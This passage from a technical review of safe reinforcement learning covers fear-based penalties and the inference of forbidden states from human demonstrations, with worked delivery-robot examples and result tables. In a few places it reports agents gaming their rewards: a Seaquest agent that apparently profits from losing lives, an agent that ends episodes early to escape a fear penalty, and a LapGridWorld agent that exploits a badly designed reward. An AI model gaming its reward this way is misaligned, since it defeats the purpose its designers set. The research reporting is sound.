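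In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The ordinary agent settled into failing at a constant rate. Intrinsic fear did far better, but only with a wide enough fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent an earlier and more gradual signal. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

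They also tested three Atari games with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three, but the effect on catastrophes varied:

- In Asteroids, where the player steers a ship among rocks, the agent also had fewer catastrophes.
- In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The ordinary agent explored at random for a few thousand episodes without scoring. The fear penalty gave the agent something to learn from before its first crossing, and it improved quickly.
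- In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, the agent earned much more reward but died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing in which losing lives pays off.

The Seaquest result shows the main weakness of a penalty compared with a blocker. An agent will still enter dangerous states if the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. That may be reasonable in a video game, but it conflicts with a definition of catastrophe as unacceptable under any circumstances.

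In the Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe, and the game recorded these automatically, so no person had to label them. On a real task, a person would have to recognise each catastrophe afterwards. This should take much less time than checking 166 observations per catastrophe, as the Pong overseer did. But the danger buffer starts empty, so some catastrophes still have to happen before the fear model can learn from them.

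### Fear without dying first

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to remove the need for those first catastrophes. They compare their method to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. They staged 38 short image sequences that approach the danger and 38 that do not, and trained a neural network with a memory to tell them apart. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever its last three observations resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

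The test used Sidewalk, a simulated street scene in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the road. Stepping into the road ends the episode but gives no negative reward, so the agent gets no direct sign that it made a mistake. The table shows averages over five runs, with episodes limited to 150 steps.

| Agent | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 steps |
| Fear of single images | 61 steps |
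| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 steps |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 steps |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 steps |

With the low and middle thresholds, the agent survived a little longer but almost never reached the goal. Its average task reward was 0.001 at best, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that had access to an optimal policy. Sanchez and colleagues describe the low-threshold agent as extremely risk-averse.

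The agent whose fear network took single images as input died sooner than the agent with no fear network. The network gave a small penalty at every step, so the agent could reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. Any fear penalty can have this effect if it stays high in states the agent can't avoid and stops when the agent dies.

### Newer fear signals

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built SAGE, which uses fear both as a penalty and as a reason to hand control to an expert. Several neural networks predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. The fear score is a weighted average of this probability and the networks' uncertainty. If the score exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over and the agent learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the agent's recent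 predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar traffic.

SAGE also addresses the trade-off in Seaquest. It gives each violation a negative value so large that, in theory, a path leading to a violation within a set number of steps always scores below a safe one. But the Pong experiments of Saunders and colleagues showed that a large penalty is not sufficient by itself.

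Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on 100 driving scenarios from Waymo recordings, altered so that other cars drove more dangerously. SAGE collided in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method and 43.8% for a standard learning agent. An expert had helped SAGE during training, though not during the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear. The expert was another trained policy rather than a person, and the simulator recorded the violations.

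One weakness of SAGE is that it averages the uncertainty each network outputs instead of measuring how much the networks' predictions differ. If the predictions conflict but each network outputs low uncertainty, the uncertainty part of the fear score stays low.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, replace the fear radius with a gradual measure. Their method, Safe-CRL, trains robots to reach a goal and stay there. A small network learns only from whether and when each episode ended in failure. It estimates the survival mass Z, the probability that a randomly chosen future moment comes before the failure, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen. The agent then adds log Z to the score of each action. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the paper, a certain failure has these effects:

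| Steps left before failure | Z | log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | -3.0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | -1.7 |
| 100 | 0.63 | -0.5 |
| 500 | 0.99 | -0.01 |

The warning therefore starts early and grows stronger as failure approaches, much like the useful graded outputs in Cart-Pole. The method also has no fear factor to tune, because the derivation fixes the weight of log Z at 1.

Safe-CRL increased average survival time on all 12 simulated tasks. On one task, a humanoid robot had to reach a goal without falling, and its time at the goal rose from 22 to 266 steps out of 1,000. But on five of the 12 tasks, the robot reached the goal in a smaller share of episodes. As with the original fear model, the robots had to fail many times during training to provide the labels.

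### Which moment caused the violation?

A fixed fear radius treats every state within a set number of steps before a catastrophe as equally dangerous. If a robot falls because of a wrong turn it took 30 steps earlier, a radius of 5 misses the mistake, while a radius of 30 includes it but also labels many harmless states as dangerous. Several newer methods use labels on whole trajectories, the recorded sequences of states and actions, to try to learn which moments mattered.

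In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) ask only whether a trajectory, or its first part, was acceptable. Their model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to predict the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. If the factors for four steps are 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, their product is 0.28, so the model predicts that the trajectory is probably unacceptable, mainly because of the third step. Each step gets a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its factor, here 0.01, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.05. A standard algorithm can use these penalties to train a policy that keeps the expected total below a limit. For at least 90% of trajectories to be acceptable, the limit is -log 0.9, or about 0.11.

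The policy and the model improve together. As the agent produces new trajectories, the system selects for labelling the ones the model is least certain about. It also mixes old labelled trajectories into later training so the model doesn't forget them.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. The simulator allowed up to 25 unsafe steps per episode, such as steps above a speed limit, and labelled any trajectory with more than 25 as unacceptable. The agent wasn't told which steps were unsafe or how many were allowed. TraCeS kept the average number of unsafe steps within the limit on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method with the same information exceeded it on seven. But allowing 25 violations per episode is much looser than banning catastrophes.

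TraCeS still met the limit on all 12 tasks with only 1,000 labelled trajectories, but these labels contained more information than a single verdict on each trajectory. On the longest tasks, the simulator checked every 20 steps whether the trajectory was still acceptable, which located the violation to within 20 steps. When each trajectory had only one label, given at the end, TraCeS exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, even with 5,000 labelled trajectories. It exceeded the limit on three of four when the labels were more frequent but one in five was wrong.

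A small study also tested TraCeS with a human labeller, who watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories, TraCeS stayed upright in 66.7% of test episodes, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% for two other methods. Each method had only 30 test episodes, so TraCeS led the second-best method by five episodes. TraCeS does not prevent violations during training.

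A method can learn from existing recordings without causing new accidents. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, use a few trajectories labelled as bad and a large unlabelled collection of both good and bad ones. They suggest that companies could use records of car accidents, or chatbot replies that users reported as toxic.

An unlabelled trajectory may be as bad as a marked one, so SafeMIL compares groups. If a tenth of the unlabelled trajectories are good, a random group of 32 contains at least one good trajectory 97% of the time. Such a group should have a lower average cost than a group of 32 bad trajectories, provided the bad ones are about equally bad. The model learns per-step costs that fit these comparisons, and the agent then imitates mainly the low-cost trajectories. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety result 3.7 times better than the best competing method's.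 *OSIL* (2026) also learns per-step costs from marked and unlabelled trajectories.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal closer to a person shouting "stop". Each unsafe recording ends at the first violation and has a single label there. A neural network reads the recording step by step and predicts whether it will end in a violation. The cost of a step is the amount by which it raises the prediction. If the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the third step gets the largest cost, 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to 1 for an unsafe recording and 0 for a safe one. Gelo and colleagues prove that, because the totals stay the same, spreading out the cost doesn't change which policy is best.

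Experiments tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a hazardous region, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. Violations fell about fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. In the driving task, the method was also more robust than competing methods to stop signals that came up to 15 steps too early or too late. An automatic evaluator gave the signals, so the experiments didn't test the less regular mistakes of a human overseer.

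Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds statistical associations rather than causes. If drivers in the recordings often brake hard just before a collision, the network may learn that hard braking predicts a collision and give it a high cost. An agent trained on these costs could then brake less readily in an emergency.

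## How are forbidden states inferred from safe demonstrations?

Suppose a person drives the delivery robot across the building ten times. Each time they take the corridor, for a total reward of -3, although the stairwell route would have earned -2. If the person knew about the stairwell route and wanted to save time and battery charge, something must have kept them off it. Constraint inference relies on this reasoning.

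To detect that the person gave something up, the method needs a prediction of what they would have done without any constraint. It therefore assumes a nominal reward, which is the task reward before any constraint is added. Here, the nominal reward is the reward for time and battery charge.

### Cheaper routes that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the corridor has a cost of 3 and the stairwell route has a cost of 2. The algorithm is given the cost function, how the system moves, and where each trip starts and ends. It assumes that a demonstration is the lowest-cost permitted way to do the task, and generates other trajectories with lower costs. Each of these must contain at least one forbidden state, because otherwise the person would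 have preferred it.

The algorithm then divides the space into cells and looks for a way to mark each one as safe or forbidden. Every cell on a demonstrated trajectory must be safe, and every lower-cost trajectory must contain at least one forbidden cell. Many markings may fit, so to find which cells are certainly forbidden, the algorithm assumes each cell in turn is safe and checks whether any marking still fits. If none does, the cell must be forbidden.

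If a trajectory scores better than the demonstration and passes through 20 cells that no demonstration visited, at least one of those cells must be forbidden, but the trajectory doesn't show which. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate better-scoring trajectories that follow a demonstration except in a few places. If such a trajectory enters only one unvisited cell, that cell must be forbidden.

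They illustrate the gain on a 5×5 grid with a hidden U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrated paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations could not show which of the last three sets is correct, because the sets differ on two cells and no task has a more efficient path that goes through only one of the two.

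Chou and colleagues also prove that, in general, if the system moves at most Δx per time step, demonstrations can show a state to be forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. Any path to a deeper point passes through this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the person avoided the path. If the delivery robot moves half a metre per step, demonstrations can show at most the outer half metre of the stairwell to be forbidden. Knowing that whole layer would keep the robot out, because it could not jump over it. But the algorithm often recovers only part of the layer. When the cost is path length, for example, it learns nothing certain about the middle of a long straight edge, because no shorter path touches the region there at just one point.

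People rarely take exactly the lowest-cost permitted route, so Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration costs at most a fraction δ more than the best permitted trajectory. A trajectory is then certainly forbidden only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, the limit for the corridor is 3/1.1 = 2.73, so the stairwell route, which costs 2, must still be forbidden. With δ = 0.5, the limit falls to 2, and we can no longer infer from the ten trips down the corridor that the stairwell route is forbidden.

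They tried this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory whose cost was at least 10% lower than the person's as certainly unsafe, and gave the rest a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as the cost approached the person's. The resulting map had larger errors than the maps from their other experiments. They had expected this, since some of the labels were bound to be wrong.

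The algorithm doesn't learn whether the laboratory is forbidden. The route through it costs 5, so a person who took the corridor had no reason to consider that route either way.

### Choosing the most likely constraints

When several forbidden sets fit, Chou and colleagues let the designer supply a preference among them, such as a preference for smooth shapes. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a ranking from a model of how people choose. In this model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward R:

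P(trajectory) = e^R / Z

Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A forbidden trajectory has probability 0. The person therefore usually chooses well, but sometimes takes a worse route. (A factor β in front of R sets how strongly the person favours better routes. Scobee and Sastry leave it out by treating it as part of the reward, which amounts to β = 1.)

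For the delivery robot, the model gives these probabilities:

| Constraint | A (stairwell) | B (corridor) | C (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| A forbidden | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| A and C forbidden | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A is forbidden, each trip down the corridor is about 3.4 times as likely as if it is allowed, and ten such trips are about 200,000 times as likely. This is overwhelming evidence that the stairwell route is forbidden. If C is forbidden as well, each trip is only 1.14 times as likely as if A alone is forbidden, and all ten are 3.6 times as likely. Even if the laboratory were allowed, the person would have avoided it on all ten trips 28% of the time because it is slow.

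The same calculation works for any number of trajectories. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can raise their likelihood only by making Z smaller. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that excludes the trajectories with the most total probability without it, while allowing every demonstration.

Without a further restriction, the best answer would always be to forbid everything that no demonstration contains. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that several states may share, such as a wet floor). The algorithm repeats three steps:

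1. Under the constraints found so far, calculate what share of the expected trajectories would include each candidate at least once.
2. Leave out every candidate that occurs in a demonstration, and pick the one with the largest share.
3. Measure how much closer this constraint would bring the predicted trajectories to the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is above a threshold, add the constraint and start again. Otherwise, stop.

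Picking the best candidate constraint at each step does not always produce the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints chosen this way remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size, and at least 75% as much when there are two constraints.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. When every demonstration takes the corridor, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the corridor's predicted probability. It starts at 1.35, drops to 0.13 when the algorithm forbids A, and reaches 0 when it also forbids C. The last improvement, 0.127, is slightly above the threshold of 0.1 used in the paper's experiments, so the algorithm would forbid the laboratory too. With a threshold of 0.2,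 it would leave the laboratory open.

The result also depends on how carefully the person is assumed to choose. With β = 2, a person would hardly ever pick a route as slow as C, so its absence from the demonstrations is even less surprising. Forbidding the laboratory would then improve the divergence by only 0.018, which is too little to meet the paper's threshold, so the laboratory would stay open. These settings, which the designer picks, change the result for the laboratory but not for the stairwell.

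### Missed and spurious constraints

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9×9 grid, where an agent had to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving up, down, sideways or diagonally. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action and then forbidden states. It missed other constraints, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

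Using more demonstrations or a higher threshold led to fewer false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the demonstrated behaviour very closely, but many of them were false. A good fit to the demonstrations therefore doesn't show that the constraints are right.

The other test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares as forbidden, which made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free squares. A lower threshold might have recovered the missing squares, at the risk of marking more free ones.

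These two errors have different consequences for a safety system. Missing a forbidden square behind a marked one does little harm if the robot approaches from the same side as the volunteers, but a robot that starts elsewhere or has a different goal might have a good reason to cross the missed square.

### Neural networks for larger problems

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm goes through every state and action, so it requires a finite list of them. It also requires a model of how each action changes the state. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. It replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step rules it out.

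Training alternates between two stages. In one, an agent learns in a simulator to earn as much nominal reward as it can while taking only steps the network currently allows. In the other, the network learns to score the steps in the demonstrations higher and the steps the agent took lower. An extra term in the training objective favours scores near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

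In the delivery example, the agent first takes the stairwell route. Training lowers the network's score there and raises it in the corridor. The agent then switches to the corridor, and its trips begin to resemble the person's. On steps they share, the upward and downward updates largely cancel, so the score changes little. Since the agent explores the laboratory only occasionally, the score there depends heavily on how the network generalises and on the term that favours permission.

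Fully retraining the agent after every update to the network would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse the agent's earlier trajectories, reweight them to match the current network, and stop when the old and new policies differ too much. Both the reweighting and the early stopping were important in their tests.

They ran three main experiments:

- In LapGridWorld, an agent should drive clockwise around a track and earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a golden tile. Without constraints, it steps back and forth on one tile and earns more than the demonstrator, who drives around as intended.
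- HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with 18 state variables. It finds running backwards easier than running forwards, so the researchers forbade any position more than 3 units behind the start.
- Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables and the same forbidden region.

In all three tasks, Anwar and colleagues' method reached about the same reward as the demonstrator, with few violations. A network trained only to tell demonstrations from unconstrained trajectories did much worse. A modified imitation-learning method did equally well on these tasks, but only the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method also worked on two differently built robots. In LapGridWorld, the agent's mistake was exploiting a badly designed reward, and the demonstrations corrected this even though nobody had described the loophole.

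### What the inference assumes

All of these methods treat a choice as evidence of a constraint, which is reasonable only under several assumptions:

- The nominal reward is known, and it is what the person was pursuing. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, make this assumption because it is difficult to say whether a behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. If the person took the corridor to greet a colleague, the method would still forbid the stairwell route.
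- The person is close to optimal, or makes the kind of mistakes that the model expects. Someone who has never heard of the stairwell route seems to be avoiding it.
- The demonstrations contain no violations. If one trip in a hundred goes along the stairwell, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can never forbid that route, however strong the evidence from the other 99.
- Actions have predictable results. The formula for the probability of a trajectory is exact only when chance plays no part in how the state changes.
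- The true constraint is one that the method can express. If the state does not include the weight of the robot's load, no method can discover that the person avoids the edge only with heavy parcels.
- Everyone who gives demonstrations obeys the same constraint, and it does not change over time.

The assumption about violations is awkward for learning about catastrophes because someone has to sort the safe recordings from the unsafe ones before training. This brings back some of the labelling that demonstrations were supposed to avoid. Most later work tries to relax one of these assumptions.

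### Constraints that hold on average

Gaurav and colleagues allow occasional violations by using soft constraints. For example, a hard constraint of 3 units of energy applies to every trajectory, while a soft one applies to the average across trajectories, so one may use 4 units if others use less. Soft constraints make sense when chance affects the outcome, because even a careful person can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

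Gaurav and colleagues' method also alternates between updating an agent and updating a learned constraint. It first finds the best policy whose average cost is within a fixed limit. It then changes the constraint to make the agent's past policies more costly while keeping the average cost of the demonstrations within the limit. They prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the agent ends up behaving like the demonstrator, provided that only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward. The practical version replaces a difficult optimisation with a simpler one and loses this guarantee, though it still converged in their experiments.

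The upward and downward updates conflict on steps that the agent and the demonstrator share. To deal with this, a separate model estimates how closely each of the agent's trajectories resembles the demonstrations, and close matches get little or no weight. The constraint then changes mainly where the agent does something that the demonstrator did not.

If two of a hundred demonstrations go along the stairwell, a soft constraint can accommodate them and still discourage the route. The robot may then take that route about as often as the person did, which is acceptable when the aim is to limit energy use but not when it is to prevent a catastrophe.

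### Chance and uncertainty

Randomness in the environment also makes it harder to tell why a trajectory is missing from the demonstrations. The person may have avoided it, or it may require an unlikely accident. According to Liu and colleagues, McPherson and colleagues handled this in 2021 with a model that evaluates each action using only what the person knew at the time, so lucky or unlucky outcomes don't count. The model forbids an action if the probability of landing in a forbidden state exceeds a limit. If the corridor floor is wet and the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding to the stairs, the corridor can stay open, whereas a ban on any risk would close it.

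Other methods output probabilities instead of a single set of constraints. We can see the advantage in the delivery example. Suppose that, before any demonstration, routes A and C each have an independent 50% chance of being forbidden, and that the corridor is known to be safe. Under Scobee and Sastry's model of choice, the probabilities then change as follows:

| Trips, all down the corridor | A is forbidden | C is forbidden |
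|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 78% | 53% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The figures for C show that one trip reveals little about the laboratory, but that weak evidence adds up over many trips if the model of how people choose is correct. The rise to 93% depends on the assumption that an unconstrained person would take the slow route about one time in eight. If an unconstrained person would never take it, twenty trips reveal nothing about the laboratory, and the 93% is an artefact of the model.

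According to Liu and colleagues, Papadimitriou and colleagues developed a method of this type in 2023 for environments with a finite list of states. That same year, Liu and colleagues published VICRL, which extends the idea to continuous states. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a distribution over how permissible the action is, which distinguishes actions that are probably allowed from those whose permissibility is highly uncertain.

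In 2024, Subramanian and colleagues proposed a method that lets the designer choose a confidence level and aims to output a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. If the designer asks for 95%, the laboratory in the example above has to be off limits, because there is far more than a 5% chance that it is forbidden. More demonstrations of trips down the corridor will not change this. The designer can also use the method to check whether the agent performs well enough at the required confidence, and stop collecting demonstrations once it does.

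Researchers have also started to relax the assumption that all demonstrations share a single constraint. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues that groups the demonstrations by the type of person who probably produced them and infers a separate constraint for each group. Liu and colleagues list constraints that change with traffic or weather as an open problem and note that most tests still take place in simulation.

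### Constraints on the order of events

Some rules depend on what has already happened. A robot that must wait for a green light may cross the same spot safely at one moment and not at another. A classifier that classifies each step separately cannot express such a rule unless the state includes the relevant history.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers these rules as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". There are too many possible formulas to check them all, so it searches with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of simple formulas, swaps parts between them, changes parts at random, and keeps the ones that score best. A formula's score is the share of the agent's earlier trajectories that violate it, or zero if any demonstration violates it. Long formulas lose points. The agent then learns the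 best policy it can under the highest-scoring formula, and the search begins again with the new trajectories added.

In one navigation test, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue regions until coming within 0.08 of a green one. The method recovered a formula from 20 demonstrations with nearly the same structure and with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. A person can read such a formula and correct it, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

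Across four simulated tasks, Cho and colleagues' method broke the true rules less often than five competing methods, though still fairly often. In the hardest task, a gripper had to push a peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact with the side. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees. When the tilt was 45 or 90 degrees, 63.3% of the trajectories broke the rule at some point, usually by a small margin. For one formula learned for this task, 11.2% of the trajectories that obeyed it still broke the true rule. Many of the violations therefore seem to come from the agent failing to obey the learned formula. The researchers partly blame the training algorithm, which shares a weakness with fear models because it treats the rule as a penalty to be weighed against reward.

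They also ran the peg task on a real robot arm. After four hours of further training for each new setting, the arm inserted the peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and -25 degrees and kept it in stable contact.

### Results with human demonstrations in 2026

Many tests of constraint inference use demonstrations from trained agents, but Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) used human demonstrations in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with a person controlling a vehicle from a keyboard. The vehicle only had to stay within boundaries in Point Circle, while in Point Goal it had to get past several obstacles. The two car tasks also involved pressing buttons or pushing an object.

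SafeQIL uses a neural network to estimate how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring an explicit set of constraints. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. A further rule limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar state relative to that of a similar demonstrated state. This is meant to let the agent leave the demonstrated path when necessary and then return to it.

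The table shows the average reward and then the average safety cost per episode, where 0 means no violations. ICRL is Anwar and colleagues' method. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran it with two groups of settings, and the table gives the results for the group with the lower safety cost.

| | Point Goal | Point Circle | Car Button | Car Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
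| Agent without constraints | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| ICRL | -0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | -15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | -14.1 / 34.7 | -9.1 / 55.8 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | -3.8 / 70.1 | -0.6 / 57.2 |

Only VICRL in Point Circle came close to the human result. In Point Goal, it caused more violations than an agent that had never seen a demonstration. In the car tasks, VICRL and SafeQIL reduced violations considerably but failed at the tasks. Results varied widely between the three training runs. In Car Push, VICRL's safety cost was 55.8, with a standard deviation of 71.5.

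These results look much worse than the near-perfect ones from 2021, probably because the tasks are harder. In the simulated robot benchmarks that Liu and colleagues list, every constraint is a single threshold, such as a position no lower than -3 or a speed no higher than 1. VICRL did best on Point Circle, which is the most similar to these benchmarks because it has only boundaries. Obstacles scattered around a room form a more complicated shape, and 40 recordings cover only a small part of its edge.

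Papadopoulos and Vouros also tested an agent that learned to imitate the demonstrations without the task reward or any inferred constraint. Its safety costs were 44.8 and 34.0 on the first two tasks, about the same as ICRL's, and 98.2 and 88.0 on the two car tasks, considerably lower than ICRL's.

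## What does a constraint learned from demonstrations represent?

When constraint inference works as intended, it marks the states that the demonstrator avoided. Some of these states are harmless in themselves. A driver who doesn't want to hit a tree also avoids being five metres from it at motorway speed, because by then neither braking nor steering would help. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers all of these states together and cannot single out the collisions.

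The failure set contains the states in which the catastrophe has already happened, such as the car touching the tree. The inevitable-failure set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube, contains the states from which no available action can avoid the failure set. It includes the failure set and is usually larger, and its size depends on the machine.

Suppose a car heads straight for a wall and can only brake. At speed v, with deceleration a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop:

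| Speed | Agile car (brakes at 5 m/s²) | Sluggish car (brakes at 2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 6.25 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 100 m |

An agile car and a sluggish car have the same failure set if both fail when they touch a wall. But at 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, only the agile car can still stop. A fear model's danger states differ from the sluggish car's state here, because an agent can often still escape from them.

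### Why safe demonstrations cannot separate the two sets

If one driver of the sluggish car follows the rule "never touch the wall" and another follows the rule "never enter a state from which touching the wall is certain", they drive in exactly the same way. The first driver can't enter such a state without later breaking the rule, and the second can't touch the wall because the inevitable-failure set includes it. Qadri and colleagues prove that the two rules lead to the same best policies, whatever the reward. Therefore, no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the driver had in mind.

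The definition also allows for disturbances such as wind. A state belongs to the inevitable-failure set if no way of acting is guaranteed to avoid failure under the worst possible disturbance. The proof therefore assumes that the demonstrator never enters a state where avoiding failure depends on the disturbance being milder than that.

If both sets fit the demonstrations equally well, the learned constraint depends on which one the algorithm picks. Qadri and colleagues determine which one is picked by the algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023).

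### One constraint for many tasks

Like Anwar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues alternate between training a policy and updating a constraint, but they treat this as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The constraint player looks for the constraint that penalises the policies found so far most heavily relative to the demonstrations.

When the demonstrations cover only one task, the constraint player tends to forbid every state missing from them, because training methods usually keep the policy random enough to visit every state it can reach. A kitchen robot that has only seen people make toast could learn that the sink is off limits.

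Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks in the same environment, each with its own known reward and policy player, and one constraint has to work for all of them. Demonstrations of washing up show that using the sink is allowed, but no demonstration includes a broken plate.

More tasks would also help with the delivery robot's laboratory, since trips down the corridor reveal little about it. If a parcel had to go to a room just behind the laboratory, the fastest route would be through the laboratory, so it would be informative to see whether the person went through it or around it.

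Determining the constraint everywhere takes many tasks. Kim and colleagues show that it can require as many different demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce each demonstrator's reward. A grid with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned policies are on average nearly as safe and as rewarding as the demonstrator's, though they may still do badly on a rare task. The number of training tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

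One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so, and each of the ten tasks had a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, also failed. Training one constraint on the data from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

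### Why the algorithm finds the larger set

Qadri and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this game and show that one round is enough. At the start there is no constraint, and the learner's objective rewards randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. A classifier then learns to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

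c(s) = log(learner's visits to s / demonstrator's visits to s)

where visits are relative frequencies. If the demonstrator never visits a state, the score is infinite and the algorithm forbids the state. A safe demonstrator never visits the inevitable-failure set, so the algorithm forbids all of it. If the demonstrator visits every other state at least occasionally, the algorithm forbids nothing else.

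That last condition is the coverage assumption. The theorem satisfies it by assuming that the demonstrator also acts somewhat randomly, but people rarely act randomly enough to visit every safe state. The assumption is more plausible with many tasks, because only the combined demonstrations have to cover the safe states. It can still fail, for example if a driver of the sluggish car always starts braking 40 metres from the wall. The learned constraint will then include the driver's extra margin as well as the 25 metres that the brakes require.

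### Agile and sluggish cars in simulation

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The car's state was its position and heading. An outside disturbance could push it at a speed of up to 0.6 in each of two directions. The agile version could reverse at up to 0.9, so it could hold its position when facing the obstacle. The sluggish version could reverse at only 0.1 and turned more slowly.

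For each version, they trained demonstrators that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The inference algorithm received the demonstrations but not the obstacle's location. A separate solver, which was given the location, computed the true inevitable-failure sets on a grid of eight million states.

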